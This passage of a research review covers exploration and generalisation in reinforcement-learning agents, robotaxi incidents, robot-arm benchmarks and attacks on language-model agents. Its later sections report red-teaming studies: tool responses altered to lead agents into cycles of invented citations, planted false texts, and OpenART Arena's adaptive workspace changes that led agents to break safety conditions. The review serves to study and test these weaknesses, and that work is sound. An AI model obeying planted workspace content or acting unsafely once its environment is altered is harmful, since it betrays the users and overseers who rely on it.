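| CoinRun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| StarPilot | 18.35 | 17.89 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In Heist, where the agent has to collect keys and open locks in a maze, the deterministic version finished about 5 per cent of levels, against 29 per cent with sampling and 32 per cent for random play. In FruitBot, the deterministic version did better. This comparison comes close to testing whether determinism causes failures, because only the way actions were chosen changed. However, the levels were random rather than ones where a search had found failures.

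Keshari suggests that the deterministic agents may have repeated a failing route that random play would eventually have left, but doesn't isolate this cause. Another possible explanation is that several buttons do the same thing in these games, so the most probable button may not represent the behaviour the network most favours. Grouping equivalent buttons before choosing didn't raise the scores, which counts somewhat against this second explanation. Training was also short, at 8 million steps, and left most of the policies quite random. In StarPilot, where the policy was least random, the deterministic and random versions scored about the same.

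Keshari also read the evaluation code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled actions when evaluating agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Nine did so without an explicit setting at the point of evaluation. Scores from this code therefore measure stochastic policies, and the deterministic version of the same network could do much better or much worse.

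### LEEP

LEEP, the method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, tries to make an agent random only where it is uncertain. It trains an ensemble, meaning several policies for the same task:

1. For each of four policies, the program draws a sample of the training layouts with replacement, so that each policy sees some layouts several times and others never.
2. It combines the policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of them gives it, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
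3. It trains each policy to earn reward on its own sample, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy.

Where the policies agree, the combined policy is nearly deterministic. If three of them go left with probability 0.97 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.97, taking the highest probability for each action gives left and right equal chances, so one differing policy is enough to make the agent try both. A plain average would go left 73.5 per cent of the time.

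On unseen Procgen mazes, LEEP's mean score after 25 million steps was 6.53, against 5.11 for PPO with an entropy bonus. In Heist the scores were 3.73 and 2.84. In Dodgeball, LEEP scored about the same as PPO at that point and did better only with longer training. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell below that of its untrained starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

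LEEP has no memory, so it can't eliminate an option that has failed. Ghosh and colleagues also gave PPO a recurrent network that learned to recognise the current level. The network identified training levels with over 99 per cent accuracy, but the agent scored only 5.25 on unseen mazes. An agent that can see the whole training maze gains nothing by using its memory to explore.

### ExpGen

If random actions are a poor way to explore, an agent could switch to a policy trained specifically for exploration. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, built such an agent, called ExpGen. It consists of eleven networks. Ten have no memory and learn to earn the game's ordinary reward. The eleventh has a memory and learns only to explore, with a reward at each step of

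r = log ‖o − o′‖,

where o is the current image, shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels, and o′ is its second-closest match among the earlier images of the same episode. An unfamiliar view earns a high reward and a repeated one a low reward, so this network learns to visit as much of the level as it can.

On an unseen level, the networks work together as follows:

1. Each of the ten reward-seeking networks proposes an action.
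2. If enough of them agree (6 in Maze, 8 in Heist), the agent takes that action.
3. If they don't, the exploration network takes over for a short, randomly drawn number of steps.
4. The reward-seeking networks then vote again from wherever the agent has ended up.

The number of exploratory steps is random because the agent could otherwise bounce between two places, with the exploration network moving it one way and the vote moving it back.

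With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83 per cent of unseen mazes and 74 per cent of unseen Heist levels. PPO solved 56 and 24 per cent, and LEEP 66 and 45 per cent. When the researchers replaced the exploration network with random actions, success in Maze fell to 62 per cent, so most of the gain came from purposeful exploration.

The gain doesn't extend to every game. In BigFish, where the agent eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, ExpGen scored 6.0, while a method that teaches the network to ignore irrelevant visual details scored 18.5. Zisselman and colleagues chose the required number of votes separately for each game and set it to 1 in five of the sixteen. In those five, any proposal counts as agreement, so the exploration network never acts.

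### Why exploring transfers to new layouts

The exploration network's exploration score was only 1.7 per cent lower on new mazes than on its 200 training mazes, while a reward-seeking network's game score fell by 38.8 per cent. The pattern was the same in all but one of the Procgen games. Zisselman and colleagues argue that training for reward encourages memorisation, because a network can learn a route to the cheese for each training maze. They say good exploration looks much the same wherever the cheese is, so an exploration policy contains less information about the particular mazes it was trained on.

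An experiment with invisible mazes shows the danger of an agent memorising its training mazes instead of learning to search. The agent had a memory but saw only its own position, not the walls or the goal. It learned to identify which of its 128 training mazes it was in, apparently from the results of its moves, and solved 85 per cent of them. On new mazes it did no better than a random policy.

The same idea applies to agents that learn by copying people. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing Maze and Heist. Some players saw the whole level and others saw only their immediate surroundings, but every recording showed the whole level. The players with the limited view had to search, and in one set of maze recordings they averaged 52 steps, compared with 29 for the players who saw everything. A network with memory that copied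 the limited-view players did better on new levels than one that copied the fully sighted players, even when the second network was given more recordings to match the total number of steps.

They also prove a bound on how far the copying agent falls short of the best policy. The part of the bound that concerns new layouts grows with √(I/m), where m is the number of layouts demonstrated and I measures how much the demonstrator knew about each one. Cutting I to a quarter therefore lowers this term as much as demonstrating four times as many layouts. The proof assumes a deterministic demonstrator, which may use memory, so the benefit doesn't depend on random behaviour.

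The most striking results came from a robot arm that learned to insert pegs from human demonstrations. After training on a square and a star, it inserted two new shapes in 20 and 17 per cent of attempts if the human operator had seen the hole during the demonstrations, and in 100 and 96 per cent if a mask had hidden it. But too much obstruction spoils the demonstrations. When the researchers used heavy noise on the camera images instead of a mask, the operators succeeded only 58 per cent of the time, and the robot did poorly even on the two shapes it had trained on.

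### Exploring only during training

Exploring during training can also help an agent that doesn't explore at test time. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows this on a 5 by 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, with the goal in an adjacent corner. In the test, it starts in a different corner. The agent stores a separate value for every action in every cell, so it can't estimate values for unvisited cells from similar ones.

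They compared two ways of exploring. One takes a random action with probability ε. The other always takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)),

where Q is the estimated return, t is the number of steps so far, N counts how often the agent has tried action a in cell s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. After 1,000 steps, the square root is 2.6 for an action tried once and 0.26 for one tried 100 times. Both agents learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the other did much worse and varied widely between runs.

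Jiang and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks with a method called EDE. It trains several value estimates and directs exploration to actions on which they disagree. Each estimate covers a range of possible returns, so the method can tell disagreement, which more experience could settle, from outcomes that are simply random. EDE set new records for methods based on learned values on Procgen and Crafter, a survival game. (Its agents still took random actions 5 per cent of the time in testing, according to Keshari, so these scores don't describe fully deterministic policies.)

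In the grid, the agent could visit its test starting point during training. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) separates this case from harder ones. A state is reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of arriving there in one of the training layouts, and unreachable otherwise. In a maze shown in full, moving the agent's starting point along the same corridors gives a reachable state, but moving a wall usually gives an unreachable one because the agent can't move walls.

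A designer who can only choose among reachable starting points can't defeat a policy that is optimal in every reachable state, even if the policy is deterministic and has no memory. Exploration helps with unreachable states only indirectly, as Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is at the centre. Each of four training layouts has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. Along the best routes, the colour always predicts the right move, so the agent can learn to go by colour and ignore its position. It then fails when the background is white. An agent that visits every arm under every colour learns that colour doesn't predict the right move, and it can handle the white background.

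Explore-Go begins each training episode with a random number of steps, up to some maximum, under a policy that only explores. The agent being trained starts from wherever this phase ends and learns only from what happens afterward. After training, the agent skips the exploratory phase. The method therefore changes which situations the agent learns from, but its policy can still be deterministic in use.

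In a follow-up, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) found that more exploration isn't always better. They point out that many algorithms estimate an action's value from the estimated value of the next step. Suppose the best next action reaches a goal worth 1, but the agent has never tried it and values it at 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent then values the previous step at 0.18 instead of 0.9. An agent that keeps exploring accumulates many such errors. Explore-Go avoids most of them because the agent tries to solve the layout from each new starting point, and so learns what its own choices lead to.

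Agents trained on 200 layouts of four rooms joined by doorways and were tested on 200 layouts they could not have reached during training. Explore-Go improved the test results of both DQN and PPO for the same total number of steps, although its agents learned from only some of those steps. A DQN agent that explored continuously covered more of the possible states and actions than one with Explore-Go, but it estimated values less accurately and did worse on new layouts.

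Less direct evidence comes from language models. *EEPO* (2025) tracked a model during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and found that its answers quickly became nearly deterministic. It also reports that the model's accuracy kept rising on the test set for those problems but fell on a different set of competition problems. This fits the idea that too little exploration harms generalisation, but the more deterministic answers and the drop in accuracy could have separate causes.

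### Agents that learn to use their memory

ExpGen's designers had to specify when it explores. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains agents to adapt to new tasks, and an agent with memory can learn when to explore. But *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these agents usually get several episodes in a new environment. If a layout attack has to succeed only once, the agent gets no practice episodes in the new layout.

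Meta-learning also starts from a different kind of uncertainty. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), meta-learning assumes a known variety of tasks, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes a single true environment about which the agent has too little data. That paper and *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) apply the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, whose gaps create the uncertainty.

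The results from the invisible mazes and recurrent PPO suggest that adding memory does little if the agent can score well by recognising its training layouts. Training has to make searching worthwhile, for instance by rewarding exploration directly or by providing demonstrations from people who had to search. Wider training can also help. In a first-person maze built in the game engine ViZDoom, Explore-Go improved the performance of an agent with memory on unreachable layouts, with its memory reset after each exploratory phase.

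In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) instead wrote the search rules by hand. Their agent leaves home each day to find food in a grid, sensing only the cells next to it. If it remembers where the food is, it plans a route on a map built from its own experience; otherwise, it searches. If it meets an unexpected barrier, it updates the map and plans again. If a strategy fails or runs out of time, the agent switches to another.

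In the harder grids, this agent reached the food in as little as a twentieth of the steps that a simpler agent needed when mixing random moves with moves toward the smell of food. The advantage held as long as the barriers didn't change too much from day to day and the agent could estimate its position fairly well.

### Layouts aimed at the exploration rule

LEEP, ExpGen and Explore-Go were tested on layouts drawn at random from the same generators as their training layouts, and the barriers in Madani and colleagues' grids also moved at random. None of these tests included a designer searching for layouts on which the exploring agent fails. Like the crash rates of Uesato and colleagues' driving agents, ExpGen's average of 83 per cent doesn't show whether its failures are concentrated on particular mazes that a designer could choose.

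To attack ExpGen, a designer could look for a maze where the reward-seeking networks agree on wrong actions, so the exploration network never takes over. If each of the ten networks were wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, six or more would be wrong together in about one in 7,000 votes. But they all learned from the same 200 levels, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Ruderman and colleagues found that mazes which defeat one agent often defeat others, which makes shared errors more plausible.

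Voting can even remove the protection that random actions give. Suppose that in some loop, each network gives the same wrong move a probability of 0.99. A single network that samples its actions would leave the loop about once in 100 steps. A vote among ten networks could leave it only if at least five of them chose a different move on the same step, which happens about once in 40 million steps. ExpGen is then effectively deterministic, and since the voting networks have no memory, they cannot detect that they are repeating the loop.

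A designer could also make the networks disagree near the goal. In training, the exploration network earned reward for as long as the episode lasted, and reaching the cheese ends the episode, so the network learned to stay away from the cheese. If the vote keeps failing beside the cheese, the exploration network may keep leading the agent away. Exploration is also incomplete, since a network trained the same way covered everything it could reach in only about 70 per cent of Maze levels. Under a step limit, a designer could add long side passages to use up the agent's time, or put the goal where the agent tends not to go.

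If an agent explored only in training, a designer would look for states that the agent couldn't reach in training and that mislead the policy. Explore-Go broke the link between colour and action because the agent could walk to every arm under every colour. It can't break a link that holds in every reachable state, such as the one between the cheese and the corner in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, because the mouse can't move the cheese. The training designer would have to provide layouts that separate the two.

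Ruderman and colleagues' search needed only the agent's scores, so a tester could run a similar search on ExpGen. The tester would have to run each maze several times with different random draws, and record whether the agent reached the goal and how often the vote failed to reach agreement. That would distinguish failures caused by mistaken agreement from those caused by poor exploration.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

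Exploring a maze mostly just takes extra time, because an agent can walk back out of a dead end. If a wrong guess had ended the episode in the clothing task, process of elimination would have done no better than always giving the top label, and both would have succeeded 64 per cent of the time on the T-shirt picture.

Even a small risk per step can cancel the benefit of exploring. If ExpGen took 40 exploratory steps in every maze, each with a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible accident, it would survive them all 67 per cent of the time. Its success rate would fall from 83 to about 56 per cent, the same as PPO's without the risk. A designer could raise the risk further by placing hazards wherever the reward-seeking networks disagree, since that is where the agent starts exploring.

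Zisselman and colleagues acknowledge that exploration needs limits where a wrong action could be disastrous. They suggest adding networks that estimate how much better or worse each action is than the agent's usual behaviour, and ruling out actions that these networks agree are bad, but they don't test this. The method would also rely on agreement among trained networks, so a designer could exploit it in the same way as the vote.

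Exploration during training avoids much of this danger if it happens in a simulator, where a fall or a collision does no damage. The deployed agent can then act without experimenting, though it has no way to recover if its policy is wrong. Some ways of gathering information are also safer than others. For example, the robot zookeeper can look for otters through every window before it opens a door, and a failed search only wastes time.

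## Vehicles, robots and language-model agents in use

Driverless cars, robot arms and language-model agents encounter layouts that their developers never simulated, and people sometimes arrange those layouts to stop them. Evidence about these systems is harder to interpret than results from mazes, because a learned policy is often only one part of the system and a road incident provides no comparison with a car that acted differently in the same place.

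### Cones on robotaxis

In 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A car with a cone on its hood flashes its lights and stays where it is until someone removes the cone, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The group did this dozens of times to Waymo and Cruise cars to protest the use of the city as a testing ground. Fortune (2023) quotes the group's video, which told viewers to pick an empty car, and links the campaign to a hearing on whether to let both companies operate at all hours. Mission Local describes a night when the group stopped one car from each company within 45 minutes. Company staff could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes.

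The protesters deliberately attacked the cars through their surroundings, using very few resources. This wasn't quite a layout attack, because they acted during the ride, and it isn't clear that the cars made a mistake. A human driver would get out and remove the cone, but the car can't, and driving off with a loose object on the hood might be worse than waiting. The car's regret relative to the best policy available to it may have been small.

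NPR, in a report carried by KQED, asked both companies why the cones work, and neither answered. Ziwen Wan, a researcher who had studied open-source driving software, told NPR that such software can be so conservative that a car stops even when it could safely continue. If a conservative rule like this stopped the robotaxis, their predictability was intentional. A car that sometimes drove away with a cone on its hood would be harder to disable but more dangerous.

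### Closed roads

The other cases were accidents. In April 2024, a Waymo returning to its depot pulled over in a coned-off area by a San Francisco freeway ramp, and other vehicles followed it in, some of them with human drivers. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that six Waymos got stuck. The only other way was the freeway, which Waymo's cars in the area then used only with a human driver, so the first car had no permitted route out. Staff cleared the ramp within 30 minutes, and the company sent its other cars, which had no memory of the trap, by different routes.

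In 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closures marked with signs and cones. The Washington Times (2026) reported that they entered construction zones in the Phoenix area once on April 11 and five times on April 19, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June.

The problem returned in November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the fault. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or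 collisions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states.

Nobody set up these closures to trap robotaxis, but they illustrate a risk of operating a fleet. The cars run much the same software, so a layout that defeats one may defeat the next one to arrive. Five entries in one day are consistent with this. But the counts leave out cars that met the same closures and turned away, so they don't show whether the fault affects every car that meets a closure or only a few per cent.

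The cause is also uncertain. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the software may have either wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The second explanation suggests a fault in perception, which is normally a learned component. The first could involve a learned policy, a conventional planner, a hand-written rule or their interaction. Companies seldom publish how such a system chooses its final action, so outsiders can't tell whether any step involves random sampling.

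Determinism may not have contributed to the road incidents. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will probably enter it whether or not it samples its actions. The incidents don't show whether determinism mattered, because none can be compared with a case in which only the way of selecting actions was different.

The November incidents happened after the company had taken corrective action. Simulated agents also often fail again after adversarial training, but in simulation a designer looks for new weaknesses, whereas road crews close lanes for reasons unrelated to the vehicles' weaknesses.

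### What the crash figures measure

Waymo's overall safety record is good. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82 per cent (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those two figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury-causing crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles.

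The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in an independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher.

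These comparisons come mainly from city streets. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers matched their human figures to the kinds of road its cars use, which were generally surface streets. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that the human average includes drunk or tired drivers, and that half of Waymo's crashes in the independent study happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The figures are therefore weak evidence about freeways, where the bans apply.

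Crash rates also measure average performance on the roads the cars happened to drive. A car that stops with a traffic cone on it, or enters a construction zone without hitting anything, adds nothing to the crash count, so the crash rate can be low even if some layouts stop the cars every time. A run of widely reported incidents also doesn't show that the cars are becoming more dangerous. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

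### Robot arms and moved objects

In tests of robot policies, researchers can compare how the same policy performs before and after they change the scene. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations, sometimes with reinforcement learning afterwards. The most common test, LIBERO, is a simulator in which an arm does household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket.

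A policy can score highly on LIBERO while relying heavily on memorisation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, note that the benchmark's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start. When they moved the objects further, success rates that had been above 90 per cent fell to zero or close to it. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used policies, failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units. π0.5, a newer version of π0, lasted until about 0.4, and in one group of tasks it still succeeded 38 per cent of the time.

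The arm often reached for the place where the object had been during training. Even when the researchers removed the object, the arm reached there and closed its gripper on nothing. No policy could have succeeded without the object, but Zhou and colleagues kept the tasks in the benchmark physically possible, so failures on those tasks count against the policies.

A second benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changed seven aspects of the scene separately and found smaller but still large drops. Its layout changes either add distracting objects or move the target. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of its policies and two October 2026 policies from *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

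| Policy | Original scene | Changed layout | Changed starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 4.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 76.5 | 36.7 |
| ABot-M0 (October 2026) | 96.8 | 79.1 | 60.8 |
| ΔWAM (October 2026) | 98.2 | 58.4 | 96.2 |

RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT and gets almost the same results. ΔWAM nearly solved the changed starting poses but did worse than several older policies on changed layouts, so progress on one kind of change doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

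Fei and colleagues separated the two kinds of layout change and found that adding objects did little harm to several policies, while moving the target hurt them badly. The layout column mixes both kinds, which may partly explain why the drops are smaller than in LIBERO-PRO. A policy from June 2026 fell from 88.6 to 67.3 per cent, which *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes to a limited ability to adapt the arm's path to placements outside the training data. *StarVLA-α* (2026), however, reports consistently good performance under layout changes after training on the standard demonstrations alone.

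None of these layouts targeted a particular policy. LIBERO-Plus tests every policy on the same set of 10,030 variants, 1,525 of which change the layout. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes its camera changes as random jitter and its starting poses as randomised. The scores are therefore closer to average performance on unfamiliar scenes than to the worst case.

A designer would hardly need a sophisticated search method to find failures in such policies. ABot-M0 failed on 319 of the 1,525 layouts, so someone trying layouts at random would find a failure after about five attempts on average. Random trials would take far longer to find a failure in the simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 random episodes.

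It is less clear how many of the 319 layouts would make ABot-M0 fail again. The standard procedure runs each variant only once (*DIVA*, 2026), so some failures may be due to chance if the policy or the simulator is random. *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026), a successor, measures how much each policy's performance changes from the unaltered scene, so ordinary failures don't count as a lack of robustness.

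The results suggest that randomness alone doesn't make a policy robust. π0 generates each movement from random noise, yet its success rate fell to zero when the objects were moved far enough. Zhou and colleagues found large drops across five families of policies that generate actions in different ways. If a policy has learned to reach for an object's old position, noise mostly produces slightly different reaches for that position.

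Targeted rearrangement of scenes to challenge robot policies is still at an early stage, although researchers have already used quality-diversity search to look for scenes that defeat them. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a top-down picture of the path a navigation agent had taken through a simulated home. The model looked for weaknesses, such as passing too close to furniture, and then moved one object at a time to make the route harder. If a moved object would have hit something, the program stopped it at the last free position. The method also calls for a check that the task remains solvable. The rearranged home had narrower passages and was more difficult, but the study was a proof of concept and reported no success rates.

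### Temperature zero

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools, for example by searching a database, opening files or running code. The model writes its actions as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at T = 1, 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and 99.995 per cent at T = 0.1. The formula doesn't allow T = 0, so at that setting software takes the top-scoring token every time.

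In practice, the choice of token is only nearly deterministic. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on which other requests a server is handling at the same time. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ. The output may also change if the provider updates the model or a live search tool returns new results.

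A language-model agent can still explore within an episode at temperature zero, because the model normally receives a transcript of what has happened so far. Suppose the agent is looking for a file and finds folder A empty. The transcript now includes that result, so the top-scoring next action may well be to open folder B. The agent eliminates options without any random choice, as depth-first search does. If it opens folder A again, it has failed to use the transcript.

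Because its transcript grows, an agent could also visit the same two pages many times and still leave. The counting argument for deterministic agents relies on an exact repeat of both the environment and the memory. Each visit makes the transcript longer, so the agent's configuration doesn't repeat until the program starts to shorten or discard old text.

### Traps made of false references

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, ran five agents at temperature zero in a network of academic papers. Most of the papers and their references were real. The researchers altered the tools' responses so that some references led to invented papers, which cited one another in cycles of two, three or five. Each agent could make up to ten tool calls per task. The responses came from stored copies, so changes in a live database couldn't affect the results.

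The table shows how often the agents opened an invented paper. The second column includes only runs in which the agent retrieved a paper and followed at least one reference. The last column gives invented papers as a share of all papers the agent visited in runs where it entered a trap.

| Agent | Entered a trap, all runs | Entered a trap, active runs | Share of visits wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 99.0% | 44.8% |
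| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.6% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7% | 95.6% | 72.8% |

Llama-3 looks safest in the first column only because it hardly used the tools. It was active in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered a trap in 7 of those. In any layout test, an agent can likewise look safe because it rarely moves.

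Agents that entered a trap returned to its first paper only 0.54 times per run on average, which suggests a milder effect than the infinite loops Zhan and colleagues describe. A deterministic agent without memory would have kept looping until its ten calls ran out. These agents mostly opened a couple of invented papers and then stopped or went elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, often detected that expected papers were missing and fell back on its existing knowledge. Ten calls are also too few to show whether a loop is permanent.

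The researchers repeated the test on five models released later, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models still entered traps in 73 per cent of runs on average (range 51 to 99 per cent). But invented papers made up only 36 per cent of their visits, compared with 54 per cent for the older agents on cycles of the same length. The newer models seem to leave traps sooner, but they are no better at avoiding them.

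How well the agents resisted false links also had little to do with how well they resisted false statements. In another experiment, the agents judged factual claims after searching a collection of texts, some of them planted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least misled of the newer models, giving wrong verdicts 26 per cent of the time when half the texts were false, but it entered 58 per cent of the citation traps.

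The agents never ran with sampled actions, so this experiment doesn't test whether determinism made them vulnerable. The tools also returned false information, whereas in a layout attack a robot sees the rearranged room correctly. The two measures of the traps, entry and wasted visits, don't show whether the agent completed its task.

### Workspaces that change in response to the agent

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a designer that learns from an agent's behaviour. The agent gets a harmless task and is checked against a fixed set of hidden safety conditions. The designer can change what the agent encounters in its workspace, such as files, tools and stored notes. After each round, it learns whether the agent broke a safety condition and uses the result to choose the next changes. It needs no access to the model's weights. Like the quality-diversity searches for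 robots, it keeps an archive of different successful attacks to build on.

The researchers tested each of 15 agent programs with five language models. Across the 75 combinations, the attack succeeded in 85 per cent of cases, although the agents completed 87 per cent of the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most resistant model, with an attack success rate of 59 per cent, while the rates for two others were near 95 per cent. The search aims for the best result over several rounds, so the 85 per cent figure does not measure how often any one altered workspace would cause a failure if the agent met it again.

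Some of this comes from the agent's instructions, which the designer could also alter. With one of the models, changing only the instructions succeeded about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the full attack. The benefit of also changing other parts of the workspace grew with task complexity, from about 2 percentage points in the simplest scenarios to about 17 in the most complex.

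In the median run, the agent took 37 actions between first reading something the designer had changed and first doing something unsafe. Some agents had checked the material earlier, found it safe and not checked again after it changed. Memory can therefore mislead an agent that treats an old observation as still true. This problem does not arise in the classical theorems, because their mazes never change and an observation of a wall stays true.

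The program running the model also affected how often the attack succeeded. With Claude Opus 4.8, OpenClaw and Copilot CLI both completed about 99 per cent of the ordinary tasks, but the attack succeeded 53 per cent of the time against OpenClaw and 65 per cent against Copilot CLI. Chen and colleagues found that such differences remained after they accounted for the model and the ability to complete tasks. The two programs would still be different policies if both ran the same model at temperature zero, because each sets its own inputs, tools and memory for the model.
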